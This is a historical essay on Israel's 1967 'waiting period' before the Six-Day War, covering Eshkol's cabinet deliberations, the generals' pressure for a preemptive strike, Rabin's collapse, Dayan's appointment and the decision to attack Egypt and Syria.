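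Rabin, the chief of staff, seems to have been less insistent than his officers, although Oren describes the generals as united. That day, according to Tablet, he and most of the ministers accepted that Israel had to convince the Americans it was not rushing into war. The ministers agreed to wait 48 hours while the foreign minister, Abba Eban, went to Paris, London and Washington.

The next day Weizman, standing in for Rabin, who was ill, lobbied Eshkol for a preemptive strike. The general staff called any further delay a gamble with the country's survival, and expected the war to kill ten thousand Israeli soldiers. The generals saw the expected losses as a reason to strike before Egypt grew stronger, but they could also make a minister more reluctant to go to war.

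Rabin wrote in his memoirs that Eshkol firmly rejected the army's pressure on 25 May, but the historian Ami Gluska found from the surviving documents that Eshkol was persuaded. The senior commanders and Yigal Allon, the labor minister and a former general, convinced him that Israel was in immediate danger of attack and had to strike first. He considered calling an urgent session of the government to decide. But Eban, the foreign minister, was about to ask President Lyndon Johnson for help, and Israel could hardly attack while he was doing so. Eshkol had to wait at least until the two had met.

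Rabin may have misremembered, or he may have been protecting Eshkol, since he wrote in the same memoirs that the public had treated Eshkol unjustly. Gluska's finding also qualifies Oren's portrait of a prime minister who held firm throughout. Within three days the generals had convinced Eshkol that Israel should attack, and he held back mainly because of Eban's trip.

Rabin proposed using the delay to have Eban tell the Americans that Egypt was about to attack, and ask them to declare that an attack on Israel was an attack on the United States. He said such a declaration might be the only reason to wait. Johnson replied that he could not commit troops without Congress, but he warned Egypt and the Soviet Union against starting a war.

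### Nine votes against nine

Eban returned on the night of Saturday 27 May, while the cabinet was meeting. He reported that Johnson supported Israel's right to use the straits but opposed a first strike. Rabin had opened the meeting by saying that a noose was closing around Israel's neck, an image he used again six days later.

Allon asked whether anyone thought Israel should let the enemy strike first just to prove who had started the war. Moshe Carmel, the transport minister and another former general, said that only destroying Egypt's power could save the country. On the other side, the interior minister, Haim Moshe Shapira, said he trusted American promises more than the army's ability to break the Egyptians. The finance minister, Pinhas Sapir, doubted that Israel could bear as many casualties as the Arabs could.

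Eshkol indicated that he favored a preemptive strike, but he called a recess at four in the morning so that the ministers could decide with clear heads. Two messages then arrived from Washington. One renewed Johnson's promise to organize an international convoy through the straits, and the other warned Israel not to make itself responsible for a war by striking first.

In Oren's account, the cabinet had been expected to back war when it met again on Sunday afternoon, but these messages led it to split nine to nine. Other accounts put the tie in the early hours of that day and say that every minister except Carmel voted in the afternoon to wait. In both versions, Eshkol was unwilling to go to war with half his cabinet opposed. Eban and Shapira had threatened to resign if the government voted for war, and Eshkol thought the country could not go to war on a majority of one.

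### The radio address

Eshkol had to explain the decision that evening, first to the public and then to the army. He spoke live from the Israel Radio studio, reading from a crumpled script full of handwritten changes. He stuttered and sounded unsure of himself. Soldiers listening in the Negev desert reportedly burst into tears.

The published text, Eshkol's *Broadcast to the Nation by Prime Minister Eshkol* (1967), is mostly a list of cabinet decisions. Eshkol called the blockade equivalent to aggression and said Israel would oppose it "at the proper time". He reported that other governments were increasingly ready to end it, and credited much of this to Israel's mobilization. He said he would clarify the government's position in parliament the next day. The text did not explain how long Israel would wait or why waiting was safe, so even a good speaker could not have used it to reassure a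 frightened public. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Prime Minister’s Stuttering Speech*, the broadcast made the national crisis significantly worse.

### The general staff on 28 May

Eshkol went from the studio to army headquarters. He told the generals that starting a war made no political or diplomatic sense, and perhaps no moral sense either. He said the army would have to hold its forces ready for "a week or two or even longer". He described the planned convoy and the losses a war might bring. He said he understood the commanders' discontent, but that maturity required them to stand the test.

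Yeshayahu Gavish, who commanded the southern front, replied that in two weeks the straits would still be closed and more of his men would die. Uzi Narkiss, the central commander, said young Israelis would never understand why the army had not attacked. Avraham Yoffe, who commanded a division in the south, complained that the government was keeping the army from a mission the people wanted. Yariv said Israel could not expect anyone else to do its "dirty work". Ariel Sharon, another division commander, said the issue was now the existence of the people of Israel, not free passage.

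Gavish argued mainly about military operations, while the other four talked about public opinion, foreign policy and national survival. All five opposed a decision the government had made a few hours earlier. Yoffe came closest to challenging civilian authority by implying that the generals knew what the people wanted better than the elected cabinet did, but he only complained about the government's decision and did not threaten to ignore it.

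Eshkol answered that the army did not exist to fight wars of choice, and that Egyptian troops in Sinai were not reason enough to attack. He said deterrence required patience and endurance. Yariv had argued on 23 May that Israel would lose its deterrent power if it did not respond to the blockade. Eshkol seems to have thought Israel could keep that power as long as its army stayed strong and ready. After more than an hour he had not persuaded the generals, but he did not change the government's decision.

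Oren does not quote Weizman or Matti Peled, the quartermaster general, from that evening. In the days that followed, Weizman burst into Eshkol's office, threw his general's insignia on the desk and shouted, "Give the order and we will win!" Peled's best-known outburst came on 2 June.

After the war, Gavish said the army had felt humiliated because the government did not believe it could win (Lappin, 2016, *49 years after Six Day War, archives reveal generals’ frank testimonies*). He had some reason to think the government doubted the army, since Shapira had said much the same in cabinet. The generals were therefore angry about a lack of trust as well as the delay.

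### The meeting with ministers on 2 June

Eshkol himself arranged for the generals to meet the ministers. At half past midnight on 2 June, he sent the exhausted cabinet to bed, telling the ministers they needed to hear from the generals. The two groups met later that morning at army headquarters in Tel Aviv.

In an Arabic translation of the minutes, Madar Center's *جلسة خاصة لقيادة أركان الجيش مع لجنة الوزراء للشؤون الأمنية*, the document's title dates the meeting to 2 June, but the chief of staff's office dated the document 3 June. That may be why Oren and Ginsburg put the meeting on 3 June in *Revealed, the war before the Six Day War*. Ynet's *Documents from IDF archive shed new light on Six-Day War*, which also draws on the army's records, gives 2 June.

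The date affects how one judges Eshkol. He had sent Meir Amit, the head of the Mossad intelligence agency, to Washington to learn how the Americans would react to an Israeli attack. In Oren's sequence, Amit had already reported that they would probably welcome one, so Eshkol appears to have kept stalling after he had his answer. On the correct date, Amit was not yet back, and Eshkol had a good reason to ask for more time.

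Seventeen generals faced Eshkol and ten other ministers. Yariv spoke first, describing what would likely happen if Israel waited two or three weeks from the cabinet's last decision. He said Egypt would dig in, lay mines, bring troops back from Yemen and receive some of the Soviet arms it had bought. Israel would gain nothing, and each day of waiting would greatly reduce its chance of winning control of the air.

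Quoting news agency reports and diplomats' conversations, Yariv then told Eshkol that the United States did not intend to break the blockade by force and that a number of its officials would see an Israeli attack as a convenient way out. He said that the president would be angry and Israel would be condemned, but that the Americans might not be the main obstacle. He admitted that his argument had gaps and that others disagreed. His view of the American position was still a guess, and Amit had gone to Washington to investigate the same question.

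Rabin said nobody on the general staff wanted war for its own sake. He felt that "a military and diplomatic noose is being cinched around us" and did not believe anyone else would loosen it. He warned that the war would be hard and bring heavy losses, and that the situation would be worse in a week or a month. Even a hundred more tanks would help Israel less than attacking soon.

According to Madar Center, Rabin also said that the army now wanted to destroy the main Egyptian force in Sinai rather than aim for Sharm el-Sheikh, from which Egypt controlled the straits. The American convoy could not then have satisfied the generals, because it might have reopened the straits but would have left the Egyptian army on Israel's border.

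Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet the day before, asked to hear from the air force commander, Mordechai Hod. Rabin suggested leaving the plans out. Dayan, the new defense minister, then told the officers to describe the enemy's forces fully but not to explain how Israel would strike them. The generals were asking ministers to approve a war that depended on its opening air strike without telling them how the strike would work. The idea of such a strike was already familiar to the cabinet, since on 21 May Yisrael Galili, a minister without portfolio, had asked how Israel's air force could destroy Egypt's before Egypt attacked it.

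Hod assured the ministers that the air force was ready and did not need to wait even another 24 hours. But Sofer describes the doubts many of them still had. Shapira asked what protection the cities had against bombing, and said he was ready to fight "but not to commit suicide." Zerach Warhaftig, the minister of religious affairs, did not want Israel to start the war. The health minister, Yisrael Barzilai, asked whether the Soviet Union would intervene. Rabin thought it would not fight but would join the Americans in trying to stop the war quickly.

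The field commanders were blunter than Rabin. Yoffe complained that in fourteen days Israel's only initiative had been to send its foreign minister abroad. Sharon promised the complete destruction of the Egyptian forces. He said Israel had lost its main deterrent, the Arab states' fear of Israel, because of "hesitancy and time-wasting." He argued that Israel would not survive by running around asking the great powers to save it, and he thought that even fighting alongside Britain and France in 1956 had been a mistake.

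Peled, whom Ginsburg and Sofer call Moshe, demanded to know what the government was waiting for. He said nobody had given the general staff any explanation, and that it deserved to know why it had to endure this humiliation. He said Nasser had sent an unprepared army to the border and was relying on Israel's hesitation. He added that the Egyptians needed another year and a half to be ready for war, while Israel's economy was growing weaker.

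Peled's claim that the Egyptian army needed eighteen months to be ready for war did not fit well with his colleagues' warnings about delay, since a few more days would not have made it much more dangerous. He was more convincing about Israel's endurance, because the country could not keep so many reservists away from their jobs for long.

### Eshkol's case for waiting

Eshkol answered after about two hours, speaking mainly to Sharon. He said that all the army's material strength had come from the "running around" that Sharon despised, and that Israel should not think of itself as Goliath. Even if Israel broke the enemy that day, it would have to start rearming the next, and it could not soon build its own aircraft engines. He argued that a country that might have to fight every ten years needed an ally, and could not talk to that ally one day and show it contempt the next.

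Eshkol also said that victory would not settle the matter, because the Arabs would still be there. He needed only a few more days to avoid losing the sympathy, money and arms that Israel would want afterward. When Peled asked again what they were waiting for, Eshkol replied that if he had not explained it by then, he would not explain further.

By this point Eshkol and the generals disagreed mainly about timing. Both sides drew on the war of 1956, when Israel had taken Sinai from Egypt and the United States and the Soviet Union had forced it to withdraw. Sharon concluded that Israel should have acted alone, while Eshkol had concluded that a victory was of little use if Washington opposed it. Yariv's forecast did not fully resolve Eshkol's concern, because even if the Americans let Israel attack, they might refuse to replace the aircraft and tanks it lost.

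According to Madar Center, Rabin ended the meeting by asking for an emergency cabinet session to decide on war. Eshkol refused and kept to the regular one on Sunday 4 June. But that afternoon he called a smaller consultation, where he, Dayan, Allon and Rabin supported going to war, though not before 5 June. Eban did not oppose them.

The generals' arguments that morning probably did not change Eshkol's mind by themselves. He had favored a strike in principle for about a week, Jordan had joined Egypt on 30 May, and Dayan was now in the government. The date they chose also gave Eshkol the few days he had asked for.

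The delay does not seem to have done the harm the generals predicted. The air strike on 5 June succeeded, and Israel lost fewer than a thousand soldiers in the war, far below the ten thousand the generals had feared. Nobody can know what losses an attack on 28 May would have brought, but the army was probably better prepared by June. Rehavam Ze'evi, the deputy chief of operations, later said that he and his colleagues had been "a bunch of war-horses who never understood Eshkol". He thought Eshkol had been right and that the wait had left the army fully trained for war.

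### The talk of a coup

Half the cabinet opposed war on 28 May, and the generals did not remove those ministers or act without them. Orient XXI's *How the Israeli Generals Prepared The Conquest Long Before 1967* nevertheless claims that the high command used "what amounted to a coup" against a handful of politicians who were still reluctant to fight.

The best evidence that the generals pressed Eshkol comes from Sharon. JTA's *Book sheds light on ’67 war* quotes him from Gluska's history of the crisis, which the Defense Ministry commissioned. Sharon later said he had told other generals that the army could "seize control", not to govern but only to make the decision to go to war. The generals would have told the ministers to shut themselves away at headquarters while the army began the war. He believed the ministers would have been relieved.

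Carrying out this idea would have been open disobedience. Gluska thinks Sharon was only thinking out loud, though he allows that other commanders may have had the same idea. Sharon was probably wrong about the ministers too, because many of them still had doubts on 2 June.

In a June 1968 letter, Eshkol also used the word "putschist", saying he had been sure a year earlier that a "putschist" hand was at work. Chazan (2006) quotes the letter in *מעורבותו של עיתון הארץ במערכה הפוליטית ב'תקופת ההמתנה'*, a study of the newspaper Haaretz during the waiting period. But in an interview published the next month, Eshkol applied the word to someone's methods of getting into the government, so he was probably complaining about the campaign to make Dayan defense minister, not about the generals' demands for war.

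Yossi Sarid, a former adviser to Eshkol, wrote in 2006 that there had been a military coup in civilian form. The Egyptian newspaper al-Ahram had called the broadening of Israel's government a military coup in 1967, before Israel had settled on Dayan as defense minister. Chazan writes that no putsch is known to have taken place.

The minutes of 2 June support Chazan. Yisrael Lior, Eshkol's military secretary, recalled that the officers "went on pounding the ministers' heads", but he was describing an argument. When it ended, Rabin asked for a cabinet meeting. He would not have needed one if the army had meant to make the decision itself.

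The generals also had practical reasons to obey. Eshkol never told them Israel would not attack. He asked them to wait, first for a week or two and then for a few days, so they could expect the order soon without breaking the law. Ministers such as Allon and Carmel, who had been generals, made the army's case in the cabinet. Rabin had told Eshkol that he wanted history to record that Israel had tried everything before acting.

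Before the crisis, few Israelis seem to have thought a military takeover likely. On 12 May, two days before Egyptian troops began moving into Sinai, the journalist Yosef Lapid discussed in the newspaper Maariv whether the army might seize power. He treated the question mainly as an exercise in logic and dismissed the possibility, partly because, he argued, Jews do not shoot Jews.

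## What changed when Rabin collapsed and Dayan became defense minister?

On the evening of 23 May 1967, the day Israel learned that Egypt had closed the straits, Rabin broke down. Ezer Weizman, the chief of operations, ran the army until the morning of 25 May. On 1 June Eshkol gave up the defense ministry to Moshe Dayan. Rabin's absence did not change the government's policy. Dayan's arrival made it easier for ministers to agree on war, but Eshkol was already moving toward war for other reasons.

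### A chief of staff in doubt

Rabin took the general staff's demands to the cabinet and brought the ministers' refusals back to the generals. He had recommended calling up all the reserves when Egypt first moved into Sinai, and in the following days he asked older men whether he had been right.

David Ben-Gurion, who had led Israel in the wars of 1948 and 1956, told Rabin that he had put the country in mortal danger by mobilizing and openly preparing for war. Ben-Gurion had secured British and French support before attacking in 1956, and he thought Rabin should have insisted on an ally too. Rabin also saw Dayan, who had been chief of staff in 1956 and later described Rabin as tired and unsure of himself. Then the interior minister, Haim Moshe Shapira, rebuked Rabin. By Rabin's account, Shapira asked why he and Eshkol should be bolder than Ben-Gurion and Dayan, who had lived with closed straits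 for years before 1956.

Rabin's generals were telling him that delay would lead to more deaths, while Ben-Gurion and Shapira were telling him that his own advice might destroy the state. He also expected a very hard war. In the Israeli Ministry of Defense's *Chief of Staff, Yitzhak Rabin's Testimony*, given after the victory, he admitted that he had overestimated the Egyptians' ability.

### Rabin's account and Weizman's

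The public did not learn of the collapse until 1974, when Weizman, a member of the rival Likud, revealed it about a day before the Labor Party chose between Rabin and Shimon Peres as its leader. JTA's *Rabin Will Try to Form New Coalition Along Lines of Outgoing One* gives both men's versions. Rabin said he had needed rest after exhausting war preparations and had asked Weizman to step in. He said he was away for one day, though by his own dates it was about a day and a half.

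According to Weizman, Rabin asked him to take over as chief of staff. Weizman also said that Rabin felt unable to carry the burden and believed the war would be decided in the air, which was Weizman's field. Weizman refused because a resignation at that moment would have encouraged the Arabs and hurt the army's morale. But the army's chief medical officer, Eliyahu Gilon, told him that Rabin had acute anxiety and was taking tranquilizers. Weizman then agreed to issue orders without Rabin's confirmation.

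Weizman had a political motive for speaking out in 1974, and even Ariel Sharon, a Likud colleague, rebuked him for it. But according to We Are The Mighty's *This leader had a complete nervous breakdown during the Six-Day War*, a popular account, he had already described the offer of command in a report six months after the event, so he did not make up the story for the occasion. In the same account, Rabin stammers to Weizman that his own mistakes had endangered the state.

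Rabin's version later moved closer to Weizman's. The usual explanation for his collapse had been nicotine poisoning, and Rabin did recall smoking constantly while hardly eating or sleeping for nine days. During the 1992 election campaign he told the newspaper Hadashot that he had suffered a brief "breakdown", according to JTA's *Rabin Admits He Had a Breakdown as Parties Agree to Stop Heckling*. His wife had called an army doctor, who sedated him, and he had slept for 24 hours. Oren attributes the collapse to both physical and emotional stress, which is the most plausible explanation because nine days with so little food and sleep could easily have made Rabin's anxiety worse. It is unclear whether he offered Weizman his post or only asked him to cover for a day.

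Weizman also claimed that Rabin could not make decisions for the rest of the crisis and the war. The records of 26 May do not support this. According to the Wilson Center, an officer called Rabin out of a meeting of ministers that day to report an Egyptian flight over the Dimona reactor, and Rabin returned to brief them. That afternoon he told parliament's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee that Israel had almost as many tanks in the south as the 800 he thought Egypt had there. He said Israel could withstand an Egyptian attack, and that an Israeli attack could take territory but would not break the Egyptian army (Israeli Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, 1967).

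Menachem Begin, the leader of the right-wing opposition, complained that Rabin had explained almost nothing. Two other members said Rabin had told them less than at earlier meetings. Eshkol said he too had pressed Rabin to say more about the danger. Rabin may still have been shaken, but he also had good reason to be discreet. Peres told the same meeting that he passed on what he heard there to two colleagues, and Eshkol agreed that Rabin should not discuss his war plans.

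### Weizman's day in command

Weizman spent 24 May urging Eshkol to approve a preemptive strike. According to Tablet, he had told ministers the day before that Israel had lost strategic surprise but that the air force could still achieve tactical surprise. That is, the Egyptians now expected a war but would not know when the aircraft were coming.

Before Rabin fell ill, ministers had agreed to wait for Eban's talks in Washington, and Weizman could not get them to cut the delay short. Rabin was back at work well before the cabinet's all-night meeting of 27–28 May, when Eshkol told ministers that he favored a preemptive strike. After returning to work, Rabin supported waiting for Eban. Weizman, who had made the army's case for a day in Rabin's absence, had fewer doubts about it than Rabin did. The difference might have mattered more if Rabin had still been ill when Eban returned and the cabinet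 met.

Moltke broke down in August 1914 when the Kaiser appeared to be stopping the war, whereas Rabin seems to have feared that he was causing one.

### Why Eshkol held both offices, and who wanted him to give one up

Eshkol had taken over both the premiership and the defense ministry from Ben-Gurion in 1963. He had some claim to the defense post because he had been the ministry's first director-general in 1948. As minister he bought American tanks and aircraft and doubled the armored corps' ammunition reserves, which had been enough for only three days of fighting. But he had never commanded troops. Because he held both offices, there was also no other minister between him and the generals, and on 28 May he had to face them alone.

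Three parties wanted to change this arrangement. The National Religious Party, led by Shapira, was already in the government. Gahal, a right-wing bloc led by Begin, was in opposition with 26 seats. Rafi, which Ben-Gurion had founded with Dayan and Peres after falling out with Eshkol, had ten seats.

Their first candidate was Ben-Gurion, not Dayan. Even Begin, Ben-Gurion's bitter enemy, tried to persuade Eshkol to step down in Ben-Gurion's favor, according to *What Turned Ben-Gurion From a Hawk Into a Dove?* (2017). Oren says Begin also proposed a war cabinet led by Ben-Gurion, with Eshkol as a deputy. Eshkol answered that "these two horses cannot be hitched to the same wagon." Yated reports that he told a cabinet session he would leave the government if that would save the Jewish people, but would not sit in it with his rival, apparently Ben-Gurion. He asked who else was prepared to leave,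 and Shapira said he was.

Ben-Gurion thought Israel should not go to war without an ally. At a press conference he said that an army in a democracy acts on the instructions of the civil government, not on its commanders' judgment. The campaign against Eshkol therefore began partly as an attempt to bring back Ben-Gurion, who was more cautious. Shapira supported the campaign but opposed war. When Shapira began backing Dayan, Eshkol asked him, "You want Dayan and you don't want war?" Shapira doubted that the army could beat the Egyptians, so he may have wanted a defense minister with the experience to judge the army's promises.

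On 26 May Eshkol made a smaller offer to the parliamentary committee. He suggested replacing a ministerial committee of fourteen with a group of five to seven men, including opposition members, that would meet every day. He said people were talking about a wider government as though it were worth 100 airplanes and 500 tanks, which he did not believe. He compared them to a matchmaker who announces that half the work is done because the other side has agreed.

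Eshkol's faltering broadcast two days later made this position hard to hold. The newspaper Haaretz wrote that the government as it stood could not lead the nation in its time of danger. Citizens for Eshkol, a group formed to support him in the 1965 election, called for a national government that would include Dayan and Ben-Gurion. Mothers and wives of mobilized soldiers had already gathered outside his office to demand Dayan as defense minister.

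Some officers shared this wish, but the general staff mainly demanded an order to attack. When Weizman burst into Eshkol's office to demand one, he also asked why the prime minister was wasting his time with Dayan.

### Dayan instead of Allon

Golda Meir, the secretary of Eshkol's party, Mapai, tried to find Dayan a post other than defense minister, suggesting to Peres that Dayan could become deputy prime minister or take over the southern command. In Oren's account, Dayan would accept only the defense ministry, although Dayan later wrote that he had been willing to command the southern front.

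Eshkol preferred Yigal Allon, the labor minister, who had been one of Israel's leading generals in 1948. But Allon was already in the government and his party was allied with Eshkol's, so promoting him would not have brought in Rafi and Gahal, as appointing Dayan would. Dayan was also more popular, and the public remembered him for the victory of 1956, in which Allon had played no part. Eshkol's preference for Allon had little to do with avoiding war, since Allon was among the cabinet's most determined supporters of an attack.

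Jordan's pact with Egypt on 30 May ended the bargaining. Avnery, then a member of parliament, recalls that Israelis took the pact to mean they had to destroy the Egyptian army before other Arab forces could move into Jordan. He writes that Dayan entered the government "under immense public pressure." On 1 June the cabinet agreed unanimously to make him defense minister. According to the Israel State Archives, he and Begin attended a security cabinet meeting that day before taking the oath. The new coalition held 111 of the 120 seats in parliament.

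### Who could order what

In return for the defense ministry, Dayan promised Eshkol not to authorize operations beyond the general war plan the cabinet had approved. He also promised not to bomb Arab cities unless the Arabs bombed Israeli cities first. As a further check, Eshkol appointed Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff, as his own defense adviser. Yadin could give him a second military opinion when Dayan and Rabin agreed.

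Dayan would thus direct the fighting within limits set by the cabinet, while Eshkol kept a say over when it began. The public resolution of 4 June, as the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces it, gave authority to both men together, so on a plain reading neither could act alone. But Dayan now stood between Eshkol and the army's commanders. The arrangement relied on Dayan to seek approval before giving an order, and it had no means of stopping the order if he did not.

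### From 2 June to the vote

Ministers toasted the new government on the evening of 1 June. Gluska writes that the generals spoiled the mood the next morning, when they met the ministers at army headquarters. The cabinet's decision to wait was still in force.

Dayan wanted to attack at once. Eshkol asked him that day what Israel had to do so that the Americans would not say, "But you promised to wait." Under that afternoon's agreement, Israel would go to war, as Dayan wanted, but not before 5 June, so Eshkol had at least two more days to find out how Washington would react.

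Meir Amit, the head of the Mossad, and Avraham Harman, the ambassador in Washington, returned that weekend. They reported that the United States could not organize the convoy and would not fight beside Israel. But Amit believed that the Americans would welcome a successful blow against Nasser. He had told Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, why Israel had to strike first, and McNamara had not objected. On 1 June, Abe Fortas, a Supreme Court justice close to President Johnson, had told an Israeli diplomat that Eshkol and Eban had done Israel a great service, because giving the United States time to look for other solutions had made it possible to secure Johnson's sympathy.

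The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned that Israel would suffer the full consequences if it started a war. France suspended arms shipments to the region. Johnson repeated that Israel must not make itself responsible for starting hostilities, in a letter that arrived as the cabinet was gathering on 4 June.

At that meeting Aharon Yariv, the head of military intelligence, described the Arab forces now on Israel's borders, and Eban dropped his opposition to a first strike. Eban told his colleagues that the American effort to break the blockade needed another week or more and would do nothing about the armies in Sinai and Jordan. Shapira cited Ben-Gurion's rule that Israel should not fight without a great power as an ally. Dayan replied that Ben-Gurion could go and find one, but he was not sure they would still be alive by then. Haim Gvati, the agriculture minister, said he was surprised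 that anyone expected the great powers ever to give Israel permission to attack.

Eshkol said he was convinced that the army must now be given the order to attack and must choose when and how. Oren writes that twelve ministers voted in favor and two, both from the left-wing Mapam party, voted against but later changed their position. The cabinet had eighteen members when it tied nine to nine, and Dayan, Begin and Yosef Sapir of Gahal had since joined it, so Oren's figures leave seven of the 21 ministers unaccounted for. Tablet, which draws on the released transcripts, gives no count. It reports that Shapira joined the majority and that only the two Mapam ministers, Yisrael Barzilai and Mordechai Bentov, did not. They wanted Israel first to warn the great powers that its patience had run out. If every minister took part, the majority was probably larger than twelve.

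### Did Dayan's appointment cause the war?

Eshkol had waited for more than two weeks, and Israel attacked four days after Dayan became defense minister. The Jewish Press (2012) calls the appointment a clear signal that war was coming. Dayan argued for an immediate attack, and his reputation may have reassured ministers who doubted the army.

The newcomers' votes mattered too. If the other ministers had stuck to their positions in the tie and Dayan, Begin and Sapir had all voted for war, the result would have been twelve to nine. But Eban and Shapira would still have been threatening to resign, so Eshkol needed both men to change their minds. By 4 June they had. Eban, at least, changed his because of Washington and the Arab military buildup, not because of Dayan.

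Eshkol had favored a strike in principle since late May, but he was waiting for the convoy, American understanding and agreement in his cabinet. By 4 June the convoy had failed, he had as much American sympathy as he was likely to get, and most of his ministers agreed. Jordan's army was now under Egyptian command, and the cost of keeping the reserves mobilized was rising. Rabin testified after the war that "in two more weeks" Israel would have been broken.

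Eshkol had run out of reasons to wait, which explains the decision to attack better than Dayan's arrival does. Israel attacked soon after Dayan's appointment, but this is weak evidence that he caused the attack, because the Jordanian pact hastened both the appointment and the attack. Dayan probably still made some difference, since the public trusted him as defense minister and he helped make the decision nearly unanimous. Without him, Eshkol might have waited a few days longer, but the war would probably still have come in June.

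After the war, Eshkol and Dayan both had reasons to care who got the credit. They led rival parties, and Time's *Israel Pairing Off the Generals* predicted that they would face each other in the 1969 election. Eshkol declared that Rabin, not Dayan, deserved most of the praise for the victory. In a survey for man of the year, 42 percent of Israelis chose Rabin, 27 percent Dayan and 10 percent Eshkol.

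### The order to attack Syria

Dayan's conduct on the Syrian front showed that the agreed limits had little effect once the fighting had begun. Syrian guns had been shelling Israeli villages below the Golan Heights since the first day of the war. On 8 June Eshkol wanted to take at least part of the heights, but Dayan was the strongest opponent of an attack. He feared a clash with the Soviet Union and said he would rather move the villages ten or twenty miles back. Eshkol replied that there could be no greater victory for the Syrians. The cabinet put off its decision for a day or two, and Eshkol suggested that he, Dayan and Rabin be allowed to approve an operation together.

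Just after midnight Dayan learned that the fighting with Egypt and Jordan was over, that Syria was about to accept a ceasefire and that Syrian defenses were crumbling. About four hours later he telephoned David Elazar, the northern commander, and ordered the attack without asking Eshkol. Elazar had told Eshkol the day before that he could take the heights. He had wanted this order, and it came from the minister in charge of the army.

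Eshkol was furious when he found out, but he saw no point in canceling an attack he had favored all along. "If he thinks he can do whatever he wants, let him do it," he said.

Accounts differ on when the ministers confronted Dayan. Oren puts the meeting at eight in the evening, after a day of heavy fighting. Tablet's summary of the transcripts places the main argument on the morning of 9 June. Dayan told the ministers that he and Eshkol had approved the attack, and Eshkol was evasive. Shapira protested that this was not what they had agreed. At the end of the meeting, the ministers learned that the troops were ready but had not yet entered Syria. If the transcripts are right, the cabinet still had time to stop the attack but chose not to.

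A week earlier the generals had argued with the ministers for hours and then left the decision to the cabinet. Dayan could give the order himself without persuading anyone. He had been a general for much of his career, so he was not a typical civilian. But he acted as a minister, and he bypassed Eshkol and the cabinet more completely than any serving officer had during the waiting period.

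## Did Israeli commanders believe Egypt was about to attack?

Israel's attack on Syria on 9 June 1967 was clearly not preemptive, but its attack on Egypt four days earlier is harder to classify. Between 25 and 27 May, some Israeli commanders feared an Egyptian air strike and told Eshkol so in private, but by early June the generals were arguing mainly that Egypt would be harder to beat if Israel waited.

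### Estimates before the alarm

On 27 February 1967 Israel's senior officers met in Tel Aviv with Eshkol present. Military intelligence expected no war until at least 1970. Eshkol departed from his prepared speech to ask, partly in Yiddish, whether the officers might be wrong.

When Egyptian troops moved into Sinai in mid-May, Israeli intelligence took it for a show of force. Aharon Yariv, the head of military intelligence, explained to the Israeli Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee on 26 May that Egypt had once before sent a large force into Sinai unannounced, but this time had made sure that everyone saw the columns. Yariv thought Egypt wanted prestige and perhaps hoped to scare Israel out of attacking Syria. The Soviet Union had falsely told Egypt that such an attack was under way. According to Oren, in *Did Israel Want the Six Day War?*, Israeli ministers also thought at first that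 Nasser wanted only a public relations victory. At worst, they believed, he hoped to provoke Israel into starting a war and taking the blame.

Yariv also described how the Egyptian deployment had changed. The first troops spread out defensively along the border. By 19 May large groups of tanks and infantry behind them were in position to attack, but their flanks were so exposed that an Israeli force could have driven straight to the Egyptian army's headquarters. Over the next week the Egyptians dug in and covered the flanks, and Yariv judged that their potential for attack had decreased greatly. He was still watching the Fourth Armored Division, Egypt's strategic reserve, which did not receive orders to move until after Egypt had closed the straits. He conceded that Nasser had reason to see Israel's own concentration of forces in the south as a threat.

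Meanwhile, Israeli estimates of Nasser's intentions had become much gloomier. On 21 May Eshkol told the cabinet he believed Egypt would stop Israeli shipping or bomb the nuclear reactor at Dimona, and that a general attack might follow. On 23 May Yariv told ministers that Nasser was now willing to fight a total war, and even to start one when he saw fit. Three days later Yariv was more guarded, stressing the word "maybe" when he said Nasser might start a war.

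### The flights over Dimona

Egyptian aircraft flew over the Dimona area on 17 May and again on 26 May. The reactor there was the center of Israel's secret nuclear program, so Israeli leaders thought Egypt might want to destroy it before Israel had a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War* (2017), Israel first assembled a rudimentary nuclear device during the crisis.

Rabin told ministers about the second flight during their meeting, according to the Wilson Center's *Minutes of an Extended Meeting of the Ministerial Committee on Security Issues* (1967). Four MiG fighters had crossed into Israel, and two had flown toward Dimona at 50,000 to 55,000 feet. Israel's Hawk missiles were effective only up to about 30,000 feet, and Israeli fighters had chased the intruders to the middle of Sinai without catching them. Rabin said it was impossible to bomb from that height. Eshkol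 assumed the aircraft had been taking photographs.

Rabin then asked to speak to Eshkol alone. He said that Israel had just intercepted a strange message about coordination between fighters and bombers, which might mean an air attack on Dimona. Weizman said that everything pointed to an attack by at least 40 aircraft, possibly that night. This account comes from the Wilson Center's summary of work by the historians Shimon Golan and Ami Gluska. Eshkol apparently told the other ministers only that both officers were worried, each in his own way, and that the Americans had a different assessment.

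Later that afternoon Yariv went through Nasser's options for the parliamentary committee. He said Nasser's forces could attack as they stood, but called this "the most unlikely scenario". He may have been holding back in front of opposition members, or thinking of the Egyptian army rather than its air force. Eshkol told the same meeting that Yariv considered the danger great. Still, Yariv, the officer responsible for the estimate, does not seem to have shared Weizman's certainty. When Shimon Peres asked what had changed in two days, Eshkol mentioned the larger Egyptian force and "bits of information", and admitted that Yariv could not fully prove an attack was coming.

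### The warning to Washington

The government's message to the Americans was much more definite. When Eban landed in New York on 25 May, he received a telegram saying that the Arabs were planning a total offensive and that the main problem was no longer the straits but Israel's existence. More telegrams followed.

The warning also had a diplomatic purpose. Yaakov Herzog, the director-general of Eshkol's office, told the parliamentary committee that it was partly meant to prepare for a war in which Israel acted alone, so that the Americans could not complain that Israel had "Pearl Harbored" them. According to the Israeli journalist Tom Segev, Eshkol wrote on his copy of one of the telegrams that it was all "to create an alibi".

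These remarks make the warning look like a pretext, but Gluska found that the commanders had convinced Eshkol by 25 May, which suggests that it was more than a pretext. Weizman also had no foreign audience when he warned Eshkol about the 40 aircraft. Eshkol could have believed that Egypt might attack and also seen that saying so in Washington would be useful.

Eban, the Israeli foreign minister, was less convinced. Rusk (1967), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*, reported that Eban had indicated he would not press the claim. Eban still brought up the telegrams when he met Johnson on 26 May.

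### What the Americans expected

Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Johnson that American intelligence did not confirm the Israeli estimate. At the Pentagon the same day, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, dismissed the idea of an imminent Egyptian offensive and asked Eban for any evidence he had. On 30 May, the CIA's *Intelligence memorandum on the Arab-Israeli dispute* (1967) reported no military developments that would change the findings of 26 May, and added that Israel could still attack with little or no warning.

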